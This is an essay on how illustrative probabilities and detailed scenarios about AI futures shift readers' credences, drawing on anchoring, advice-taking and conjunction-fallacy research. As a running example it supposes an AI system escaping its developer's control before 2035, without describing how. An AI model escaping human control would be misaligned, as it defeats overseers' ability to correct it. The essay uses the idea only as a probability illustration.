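# How illustrative probabilities in scenarios change readers' beliefs about AI futures

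## Scenarios, illustrative numbers and what counts as a change of belief

A scenario about artificial intelligence (AI) describes how the technology might develop and what might follow from it. Researchers, companies, governments and novelists write scenarios, which range from a page of notes to a long story with dates and characters. Many contain probabilities. An author may write that a disaster has a 30% chance of happening, but call the figure illustrative, hypothetical or "not a prediction" to avoid vouching for it. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have studied parts of the question of whether such figures still affect readers' beliefs, mostly without AI in mind.

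### Credences, scenarios and forecasts

A credence is the probability that a person privately gives to something being true or happening, and it measures how strongly they believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will stay alive until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. Here, a change of belief means a change in credence. A text can also make an event easier to imagine or more worrying without changing a reader's credence.

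"Scenario" is a looser word. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, responded to complaints of "confusion" over the basic terms of futures studies by building a shared definition from existing ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has had to use the term carefully because governments plan around its work. The IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of one possible state of the world, and treats a projection as a forecast once someone labels it "most likely". The IPCC (2007) also described scenarios as alternative images "without ascribed likelihoods".

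Writers about AI often ignore that last condition. Some print probabilities beside the events, and others present one story as the future they expect. The summary of AI 2027, a scenario about superhuman AI that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the story as the authors' "best guess", which comes close to a forecast by the IPCC's test. A definition that fits AI writing therefore has to be wider. Here a scenario is a described sequence of possible future events that the author offers for readers to think through, without necessarily forecasting it. An illustrative probability is a number that an author gives to show how a calculation or story works, without fully asserting it as an estimate. The definition includes "fully" because authors often half-assert such numbers.

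According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a single extinction probability can inform readers when its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. Otherwise, its apparent precision can hide large differences between assessments. Unclear probabilities also complicate studies of readers' beliefs. Someone who says 5% before reading a scenario and 10% afterwards may have changed their mind, or may have been thinking about 2035 the first time and 2050 the second.

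### Three uses of an illustrative number

Suppose that three writers print the figure 30% beside the same event, an AI system escaping its developer's control before 2035.

Someone writing a textbook chapter on risk might write, "Let the chance of an escape be 30%, and let the chance that an escape leads to a serious accident be 10%. Then the chance of an accident by this route is 3%." She wants to show students how to multiply the probabilities. The 30% is a placeholder, and she could have used 50% or 2% without believing anything different about AI.

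Another writes a blog on AI policy and says he would put the probability of an escape at "maybe 30%, but don't hold me to it". This is a loose guess. He has thought about the question and would be surprised if the right figure were 0.1%, but he would probably accept 20% or 40% without much argument.

The third is a novelist. In her book, an adviser hands a minister a briefing that puts the chance of an escape at 30%. The number is part of the fiction and helps make the scene tense. The novelist may think the real chance is 1%, or may never have considered it.

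Published work mixes these uses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) covers economic growth and p(doom), a person's credence that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The paper splits p(doom) into four component probabilities. Its authors knew of no expert who had ever estimated the components, so they supplied "rough numerical guesses" and linked them, vaguely by their own account, to what well-known people had said. In the resulting table of "illustrative scenarios", the row for the view that people just won't build unfriendly AI lists the components as 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, next to the name of the computer scientist Yann LeCun. These numbers are close to placeholders, since nobody elicited them, but the authors chose them to fit a real person's opinion. A hurried reader could easily think that LeCun had given them himself.

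### How far a reader should move

The usual way to describe a reader's response to somebody else's probability is a weighted average. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, traces it to work by French in 1956 and Stone in 1961. In words:

new credence = (1 − w) × old credence + w × stated number

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance from their initial belief to the stated number that a reader moves. If a reader thinks an AI escape has a 5% probability, sees the figure 30%, and afterwards says 10%, they have moved 5 of the 25 points, so w = 5/25 = 0.2. Putting this weight into the formula gives the same final belief, 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

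People usually describe w as trust, but Romeijn gives it a more exact meaning. For an adviser who will declare a claim either true or false, w is the probability that the adviser backs the claim if it is true, minus the probability that the adviser backs it if it is false. For the reader above, the model implies that these probabilities are 24% and 4%, a difference of 0.2.

This is why a placeholder deserves no weight. The textbook author would have printed her 30% whether or not an escape was coming, so the two probabilities are equal, w is zero, and the reader should stay at 5%. The same is true of the figure in the minister's briefing, unless there is reason to think the novelist got it from somebody who knew. The blogger's guess, however, is testimony, a term that *Testimony as evidence* uses for other people's beliefs about an issue. If he is at all informed, his number is more likely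 to be high in a world where escapes are likely, so it is reasonable for the reader to move somewhat towards it.

So moving from 5% to 10% is a mistake in response to the textbook, but it may be sound learning in response to the blog, and may even be too small a change. If the reader thinks the blogger has separate evidence and similar judgement, a plain average of their estimates would be 17.5%. It can also be reasonable to use a number as a starting point without knowing where it came from. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins gives the example of a buyer who starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door when deciding what to bid for a four-bedroom house. This habit helps where nearby numbers tend to be relevant and misleads where they are not.

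In the textbook case, a student may finish the chapter with a higher credence because it described a way an escape could cause an accident, one the student had never considered. The student has then learned from the argument, and the change would be just as reasonable if the author had used letters instead of numbers. So when a reader's beliefs shift after reading a scenario, its figures are not always the cause.

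Philosophers disagree about whether averaging is the right rule, even for sincere estimates. Bradley (2017), in *Learning from others*, argues that averaging is compatible with Bayesian updating, the standard theory of learning from evidence, only in trivial circumstances. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider a voter who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and then reads a columnist's estimate of 80%. Averaging gives 60%. Pettigrew and Weisberg prefer to multiply the two probabilities of winning (0.32), multiply the two probabilities of losing (0.12), and divide the first product by the sum of both, which gives about 73%. They argue that a reader of several columns should end up with the same beliefs whatever order the columns are read in, and under some neutral assumptions only the multiplying rule guarantees this.

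If the reader is at 5% and the writer at 30%, the multiplying rule implies that the reader should become less worried and move down to about 2%. The rule treats 50% as having no opinion, so 5% and 30% both count as evidence against the disaster, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone. That makes sense for two equally informed people who each started at 50%, but that is an odd starting point for an unprecedented disaster. If both instead started at 5%, and the writer then gathered evidence that the reader lacks, the reader should adopt the writer's 30%.

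Romeijn's analysis also shows that averaging is coherent only if, before seeing the adviser's number, the reader expects it to equal their own on average. This condition probably doesn't hold for scenarios. Someone who opens a scenario about an AI catastrophe already knows that people who write such scenarios tend to have high estimates, so the 30% is less surprising and should change the reader's belief less.

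When an author sincerely gives a probability of 30%, a reader could reasonably end up believing anything from about 2% to 30%, depending on what each of them knows. So the size of a shift alone seldom shows that the reader made an error. A shift is clearly an error when the number could not have given the reader any information.

### Why added detail cannot raise a probability

Another test comes from probability theory and requires no view about the author. The conjunction rule holds that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will cause a large blackout before 2030, and a 50% chance that, if it does, the government will halt the training of large models. The reader's credence in a blackout followed by a halt is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. A halt could also happen without a blackout, for example because of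 an election. If the reader thinks there is a 5% chance of a halt if there is no blackout, that adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, and the credence in a halt for any reason is 14%.

The version with the blackout is easier to picture and gives the halt a cause, but it is less probable than a halt in general. A reader who rates it as more probable has made an error, whatever the true chances are. A reader who put a halt at 5%, read the blackout story, and then raised that estimate to 14% has broken no rule. The story may have reminded them of a cause they had overlooked. The rule forbids holding inconsistent probabilities at the same time, so a researcher has to ask about both the detailed event and the general one to detect a violation.

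### How scenarios move readers, and how researchers measure it

An illustrative number can influence a reader by itself. Psychologists call a figure an anchor if people see it before making a judgement and it pulls the judgement towards it. In the best-known demonstration, the figure came from a wheel of fortune. The effect is dependable enough that *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) proposes using anchors deliberately to shift people's beliefs in experiments. Detail can also influence readers, by making an event seem more natural than a bare statement of it would. So can absorption in the story, which psychologists call transportation and measure by questionnaire. Readers also draw inferences about the author. They may assume that nobody would spend months describing an escaped AI system without believing that it could well happen. This inference is partly reasonable, although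 people also write scenarios to test a plan or to sell a book.

People seem to discount uninformative numbers only partly. *Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) reports four experiments that presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. Participants gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still moved their final judgements. How far participants moved was related to their confidence when they thought they had advice, but not when they had an anchor, which suggests that they were influenced by anchors they did not regard as informative.

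A larger body of work supports the same conclusion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. In these experiments a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise; the weight of advice is the w in the formula above. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards good ones, so the adviser's apparent quality changed the weight by only 16 percentage points. The tasks included estimating rental prices and coffee sales, which is very different from judging the fate of humanity. With neutral advisers, people took more advice on subjective and uncertain questions, so the weights for AI might well be higher.

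These averages can combine very different responses. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues found that compromise was the most common response in over 100,000 observations from 49 studies, but that people often ignored the advice and sometimes adopted it outright. If the advice is 30%, an average w of 0.2 could come from five readers who all went from 5% to 10%, or from four who stayed at 5% and one who jumped to 30%. The difference matters to a writer who worries about misleading people.

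To find the cause of a shift, researchers assign people at random to different texts. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews this method and describes the advantages of two designs. Including a group that reads nothing lets researchers measure the effect of a text compared with no text. Giving every group information on the topic, and varying only its content, should keep side effects, such as extra attention to the subject, similar across groups. To test an illustrative probability, researchers could give two groups the same scenario, with 10% in one version and 30% in the other. If the groups finish at 6% and 10%, a 20-point gap in the text has produced a 4-point gap in belief, and w is again 0.2. The same approach can isolate the effect of the story. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), some participants judged which of two urns a series of balls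 had come from, and others judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts in a small town. Both groups moved a slider between the two possibilities and earned more the closer they came to the truth.

Asking the same people before and after they read a scenario shows whose answers changed and where they started. This design needs a comparison group, because people who read nothing new may also change their answers when they think again. If the comparison group drifts from 5% to 7%, only 3 of the 5 points in the earlier example can be attributed to the text, and w falls to 0.12. Haaland and colleagues also cite evidence that people who are unsure of their reasoning give answers closer to 50%, so a confusing scenario could raise a 5% answer without persuading anyone.

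Haaland and colleagues regard numerical anchoring as short-lived, so they advise asking people about their beliefs again some weeks later. They also advise asking some questions in words instead of percentages. In one study they review, people who saw a professional forecast of the chance of a recession moved about a third of the way towards it (w = 0.32), but two weeks later w had fallen to 0.13. Professional forecasters mean what they publish, so these people were learning from real testimony, and much of that learning still faded.

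Behaviour is only a rough check on what people say they believe, and unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that a belief hasn't changed. Haaland and colleagues report that effects on attitudes and behaviour are typically much smaller than effects on stated beliefs. In one experiment, information about social mobility raised the perceived chance of remaining in the poorest fifth of the population by 9.7 percentage points but had essentially no average effect on the policies people supported.

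Market prices have the advantage that traders risk their own money and have no experimenter to please. But no one assigns traders at random to read a scenario, and other news arrives on the same day. A trader may also sell because other people are reading the scenario and will probably sell, without changing their own credence in its events.

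## The wheel of fortune: numbers that readers know are arbitrary

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed that people use the number at which a wheel of fortune stops to estimate a fact about the United Nations, even though the two are unrelated. A made-up illustrative probability, like the textbook author's 30%, raises the same problem.

### The 1974 experiment

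Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100. It appeared to stop at random, but they had rigged it to land on 10 or 65, according to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their estimate. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying for accurate answers did not narrow the gap.

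The anchoring index puts such results on a common scale. It is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between their anchors, here (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. The index is 0 if people ignored the anchor and 1 if their estimates rose point for point with it. If both groups started from the same belief, the index equals the weight w in the averaging formula. In that case, people started near 34% and moved a little over a third of the way to the number on the wheel.

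Tversky and Kahneman argued that an anchor can also come from the problem itself. They cited an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets. One paid out if a single marble drawn from a bag was red, and half the marbles were red. The other paid out if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag where 90% of the marbles were red and each marble was put back after its draw. The chance of seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, yet a clear majority preferred that bet to the 50% one. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough. A scenario that gives a high probability for each step can lead readers to overestimate the probability of the whole sequence in the same way.

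### Probabilities of war and disease

In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes surveys about the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which people cared about more than the share of African countries in the United Nations. More than 2,000 people took part between 1985 and 1987. Some first considered whether the chance was greater or less than 1%, others considered the same question with 90% or 99%, and a third group had no such question. Everyone then gave a best estimate. Compared with the group that had no anchor, people who had considered 1% gave lower estimates and people who had considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Neither familiarity with nuclear issues nor worry about war seemed to make a difference. People fear nuclear war, as they do an AI catastrophe, and have no record of past cases of either from which to calculate its frequency.

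Doctors do have such records for disease. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, surveyed 191 family doctors in Iowa. Each read about a 32-year-old woman who might have a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blockage in the lungs. The survey asked some doctors whether the chance was more or less than 1%, and others whether it was more or less than 90%, before asking for an estimate. The estimates averaged 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one. In a companion experiment, HIV-positive patients judged the chance that a partner would become infected after a condom broke, and their estimates averaged 43% and 64%. Calculated from these averages, the index is about 0.34 for the doctors and 0.24 for the patients. Telling some of the doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers did not reduce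 the effect.

The doctors' treatment plans, however, did not differ between the two groups. The anchor may have changed the numbers the doctors wrote down more than their beliefs about the patient. But the researchers sorted the plans into only three grades, and 112 of the 174 doctors' plans fell into the middle one, so a modest change in belief could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Absurd numbers, warnings and expertise

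Even an outlandish number can influence people's estimates. Plous reports experiments by Quattrone and colleagues, who asked whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether a college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. These anchors worked as well as plausible ones. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, report that even an anchor of 140 years raised estimates of Gandhi's age. The effect does seem to have some limit. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, describe an experiment in which people priced lottery tickets after seeing anchors of up to 28 times a ticket's expected winnings. All the anchors affected the prices, but the most extreme had a smaller effect in proportion to their size. So a reader who finds a 95% chance of doom absurd may still give a slightly higher estimate after seeing it.

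Warnings help less than one might hope. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) gave students an identification number close to 1,930. The students said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local Yellow Pages, and then estimated how many physicians were listed. Some of the 408 students were warned that a number in their heads could distort their answers and told not to let this happen. A control group that saw no number gave an average estimate of 219. Three groups that had learned, before making the comparison, that large numbers raise estimates averaged 487, 501 and 539. Another group was falsely warned that large numbers lower estimates, and averaged 641. One group made its estimate first, averaging 745, then read the warning and revised downwards, but stayed well above the control group.

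Forewarning did not remove the anchor's effect in this experiment, which psychologists often cite as proof that forewarning fails. Every group that saw a number finished reliably above the control group. But the correctly warned groups were nearer to 219 than the students who had answered 745 before any warning. Taken at face value, the averages imply that a warning removed nearly half of the anchor's effect. The differences between the warned and unwarned groups were not statistically significant, but with about 45 students per group and widely scattered answers, the test could easily have missed a reduction of that size. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (2022) reports three replications, with 653 people in total, in which forewarning also made no reliable difference.

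People also can't easily tell when a number has influenced them. In the same experiment by Wilson and colleagues, students who said that the identification number had not affected them still gave an average estimate of 365, compared with 219 in the control group.

Knowing the answer does protect people. In another of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, 116 students drew a slip of paper from a bag, and the number on it was always 1,930. The number raised estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations (159 at the time) only among students who said they knew little about the subject. Professional experience is less reliable protection. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a study in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience considered a rape case. A computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences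 almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months, an index of about 0.36, the same as for the wheel.

These findings are compatible because a student who remembers roughly how many countries there are can ignore the slip of paper, whereas a judge has no correct sentence to remember. Forecasters of advanced AI are in the judge's position, since they may know far more about the technology than other people without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

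### Why anchors have an effect

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by saying that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Mussweiler and colleagues give the example of someone estimating the freezing point of vodka, who may begin at 0°C, where water freezes, and go down until they reach a temperature that seems acceptable. On this account, readers who see a figure of 30% labelled "illustrative" know they can move away from it but not how far to go. A reader who thinks anything from 1% to 20% is plausible will tend to stop near 20%. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, suggest that people also stop early because they avoid adjustments that feel extreme.

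The adjustment account does not easily explain the effect of anchors that already seem plausible, since people have no obvious reason to move away from them. There is also evidence that anchors act before any adjustment could begin. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman in which 15% of people who were given no anchor gave estimates below a certain low number. When other people were asked whether the answer was above or below that number, many more than 15% said below.

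Selective recall would explain this. To judge whether 30% is too high, people consider whether it could be right and think of reasons why it could be. Those reasons are still fresh when they make their own estimate. Chapman and Johnson report that people who had compared Germany's average temperature with 20°C were quicker to recognise words such as "hot" and "sun", while people who had compared it with 5°C were quicker with "cold" and "snow". If anchoring works this way, a disclaimer beside the number would not prevent it, because considering the number is enough to bring the reasons to mind. A story would strengthen the effect by supplying more reasons. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, people who had first listed things they did that affected their health were more strongly anchored when they estimated deaths from heart disease and cancer.

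Support for this theory has weakened somewhat. Harris and colleagues (2019) reported failed replications of one of its key results. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, varied many features of the task and found that the results fitted the adjustment account better. They also fitted an account based on the range of values a person finds plausible.

That third account comes from Lee and Morewedge (2022), in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*. They distinguish the bias towards an anchor from the noise in a person's judgement, and argue that the bias can be larger when the person would accept a wider range of answers. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, they varied the size of the things people judged, because people are vaguer about larger quantities, and found that anchoring grew with size. If their account is right, an illustrative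 number will have little effect on someone who is already confident that the answer lies between 4% and 6%, however the author labels the number. The same number could have a large effect on someone who would accept anything from 1% to 60%, as many people might for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

A simpler possibility is that people treat the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, people usually have a reason for asking whether something is above or below 65%, so a listener may infer that the answer is near 65%. A label should help most in this case, because it tells readers that the number isn't a hint. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that people make this inference when the anchor is relevant, but point out that it cannot explain the effect of numbers that people believe to be random.

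### What has replicated

Anchoring is among the most reliable effects in psychology. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated 13 well-known experiments with about 5,000 people around the world and found anchoring again, though with smaller gaps between groups than in the original study. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026) combined 2,601 results and found that high and low anchors produced estimates 0.825 standard deviations apart on average. If estimates follow a bell curve, the typical person in a high-anchor group gave a higher answer than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, and the effect was much weaker or absent in several conditions.

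Numbers that people merely see in passing may not sway their estimates. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that such numbers could influence unrelated estimates, but the effect disappeared when other researchers repeated one of their studies with a much larger sample. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that the claim does not hold up, and notes that Shanks and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion from a meta-analysis and new experiments. Röseler and colleagues (2021) tried twice, with large samples, to replicate the effect for numbers flashed too quickly for people to notice, and failed both times.

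Schley and Weingarten also list random numbers among the anchors with reduced or null effects, which matters more for illustrative probabilities. In the best-known example after the wheel, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for products such as a bottle of wine, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered much more. A Swedish repetition found a similar pattern. But when Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) set the anchor by rolling dice in front of 79 students in Los Angeles, it had no effect, and a later dice experiment by Ioannidis and Offerman found none either. Both dice experiments asked for selling prices instead of buying prices, which may also help explain the different results. Still, the original wheel result looks unusually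 strong for a visibly random number.

### Which kind of anchor a scenario contains

Some numbers in a scenario are background detail, such as an economy growing by 30% a year or a company owning ten million chips. A reader who is later asked for the probability of a catastrophe has little reason to connect that probability to these numbers. Kahneman and Knetsch asked one group of Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and another group whether they would pay $200. The higher figure raised estimates of the average resident's contribution from $14 to $36, but it hardly changed estimates of the percentage of residents who would pay $100, which were 24% and 29%. Chapman and Johnson conclude that anchors have the most influence when they are on the same scale as the answer and measure the same thing.

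A probability printed beside an event meets both conditions. It is a possible answer to how likely the event is, and a reader who wonders whether it is too high is already making the comparison that experimenters ask for. So an illustrative probability is more like the anchors whose effects replicate well than like the numbers people see in passing.

The effect is probably weaker for readers than in the laboratory, because nobody makes them stop and judge the number. In another of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, 549 students used their identification numbers in different ways before estimating the number of physicians. The effect was small for those who only checked the colour of the ink and large for those who compared their number with the number of physicians. A reader who skims past "30%" is more like the students who checked the ink, while one who spends an hour arguing about the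 figure online is more like those who made the comparison.

A label should weaken the effect further. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that people were less influenced by anchors that were less diagnostic, meaning less informative about the answer. Suppose that casual reading and a label together halve the doctors' index, from 0.34 to 0.17. Then printing 30% instead of 10% would still leave two groups of readers more than 3 percentage points apart, which is a lot for people who started at 5%. (The halving is itself an illustrative number.)

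Many anchors carry real information, as the neighbouring house's sale price did in Collins's example. Plous describes an experiment in which Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents a tour of a house in Tucson and a ten-page packet of data in which only the listing price varied. The agents valued the house at $114,204 on average when the listing price was $119,900, and at $128,754 when it was $149,900. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. Plous presents this as a bias in experts, but sellers do not pick listing prices at random, so an agent who disregarded them would be ignoring evidence. Participants in the nuclear war surveys and the medical experiments may also have had reason to treat the anchors as evidence. Brewer and colleagues did not tell their participants that the 1% and 90% were arbitrary, so some doctors may have taken 90% as a clue.

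This objection explains why visible dice weaken anchoring, but it doesn't explain every result. Students' identification numbers affected their estimates of the number of local physicians, though hardly any of them could have believed that the two numbers were the same. Chapman and Johnson found significant anchoring even among people who said the number was uninformative.

An illustrative probability is more informative than a dice roll but less informative than a listing price. People who make up a number for a real risk usually choose one that doesn't seem absurd to them, so it may partly reflect their opinion. Readers may also think the author calls the number "illustrative" out of modesty, whereas they can see that a dice roll is random. The label therefore probably reduces the number's influence on readers less than visible randomness does, and some of the remaining influence is reasonable.

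### What reduces the effect

Since selective recall brings to mind reasons that favour the anchor, Chapman and Johnson tried asking for reasons against it. They had people consider a high or low number, then predict such things as the chance that a Republican would win the presidential election. Before predicting, some had to think of a reason that pointed away from the number, such as why a Republican might win if the number was low. They showed less anchoring than people who weren't asked for a reason. Asking for a reason that agreed with the anchor changed nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) replicated the result, and psychologists now call the technique "consider the opposite".

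It is the best-supported remedy, but a writer can't force readers to use it. A writer can, however, present the case against the figure next to the figure, and there is some evidence that this would help. In an experiment by Mussweiler and Strack, people who saw somebody else's thoughts about an anchored question showed less anchoring than people who listed their own, perhaps because they were more suspicious of another person's thoughts and came up with counterarguments.

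Plous suggests inventing a second anchor that is equally extreme in the other direction. Research on courts modestly supports this. According to Palo Alto University's summary of a meta-analysis, several salient numbers seem to limit anchoring in legal decisions. Replacing a single figure with a range does not seem to help. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments in which ranges anchored people about as strongly as single numbers. Writing "10–30%" instead of "20%" may be more honest about the author's uncertainty, but readers will probably still anchor on it.

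Rewards for accuracy do little to reduce anchoring, and waiting may not be enough to remove it. Mussweiler and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect was still present a week after people considered the anchor. Haaland and colleagues treat numerical anchoring as short-lived, so how long it lasts probably depends on the task. An author can at least choose a less extreme number, because *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that extreme anchors had larger effects.

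Critics, like authors, can spread an anchor. In 1986 a guest columnist in *The New York Times* argued against relying on missile defences, saying that even a system that stopped 99% of the Soviet arsenal might not be good enough. Plous points out that this gave readers an anchor of 99% for how well such defences would work.

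## The 1982 forecasters and the invasion of Poland: detail that raises judged probability

A scenario can change readers' estimates even if it includes no probabilities, because detail alone can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) by questioning 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most made forecasts for a living as analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

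One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. Poland was under martial law at the time, so an invasion was easy to imagine. The forecasters answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Those who judged the break in relations by itself gave an average of 0.14%, and those who judged the invasion and the break gave 0.47%. (Both are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.)

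A break that follows an invasion is only one kind of break, so by the conjunction rule it cannot be more probable than a break of any kind. Yet the forecasters' average estimate for it was 3.4 times as high, a gap of a third of a percentage point, or about one step on the scale. Even equal estimates would have implied that a break could not happen without an invasion. If the forecasters thought that half of all possible breaks would involve an invasion, their average for a break with one was nearly seven times too high relative to their average for any break.

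Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 245 students in Canada. Half of them judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The others judged the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%, even though their version excluded floods elsewhere on the continent and floods caused by storms or burst dams.

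Tversky and Kahneman call these groups' mistake a conjunction error. They reserve the term conjunction fallacy for people who see both statements and still judge the combination more probable than one of its parts. Their best-known example is Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

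### Why a cause persuades

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who need a probability often judge something easier instead, such as how well a description fits a stereotype or how strongly one event would cause another. An invasion of Poland would have been a good reason to break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people anchor their estimate of both events happening on the chance of a break given an invasion, which is much higher.

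Tversky and Kahneman examined the causal link between age and heart attacks with questions about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question instead combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr G., only 29% of another group made the same error.

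Adding a motive can also make an event seem more probable. Students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman report that such additions raise judged probability most when they explain the event well, seem fairly likely in themselves and would not have occurred to the reader. This may be why detail had less effect when the forecasters judged the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption. Adding a dramatic rise in oil prices raised their average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%, perhaps because anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of prices. An unfamiliar but believable cause is therefore the kind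 of detail that most raises a scenario's judged probability.

Detail also makes a forecast more useful. A prediction that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more informative than a prediction of 3% to 12%, although it is less likely to come true. Readers may partly confuse how informative a statement is with how probable it is. Tversky and Kahneman doubt that this explains the whole error, because people also make it when they bet or estimate how often something happens.

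### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first three steps all happen is 0.8³, or about 51%. For the first five it is about 33%, and for all ten it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each step would need a probability of about 93% for the whole story to have an even chance. Readers may still overestimate the chance of the whole story, as people overestimated the chance of drawing seven red marbles in a row in Bar-Hillel's experiment.

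The other 89% is hard to picture because it is split among ten ways for the story to go wrong. The story has a 20% chance of stopping at the first step, 16% at the second and 13% at the third. Every later stopping point is less probable than the complete story. So a writer could truthfully call the complete story one of the most likely single paths, even though the chance of some other path was almost nine in ten. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probabilities from scenarios favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

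The 11% is the chance that this whole story happens, and its ending may be more likely. If there is a 10% chance of reaching the same ending when some part of the story doesn't happen, that adds about 9 percentage points, which brings the ending's probability to about 20%.

### Did people misread the question?

Many psychologists have argued that the people in these experiments understood probability well enough but took the questions to mean something else. Someone who sees "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter statement to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case it isn't a mistake to judge the longer one more probable.

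Tversky and Kahneman changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% of 75 students still rated the longer statement higher. Other researchers have offered "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, so that people have no reason to assume the shorter statement means Linda is not a feminist. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of this debate, reports that fewer people then made the error, but most still did. The objection is weakest against the Istanbul result, where each person saw only one of the two statements. The longer one therefore could not have changed how anyone read the shorter one, as Collins notes of a similar version of the Linda problem in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*.

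Another objection is that "probable" can mean "plausible", and a story with a cause may well be more plausible. To avoid the word, Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared during 20 rolls. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so the shorter one wins whenever the longer one does, but the longer one has a share of greens closer to the die's. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* also describes experiments in which people bet real money on future events. Errors became less common there too, but most people still made them.

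*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that mild financial incentives led to significantly fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had found, and that the error rate fell dramatically when people could consult each other, particularly in groups of three. Readers may therefore make fewer of these errors if they discuss a scenario before deciding what to believe.

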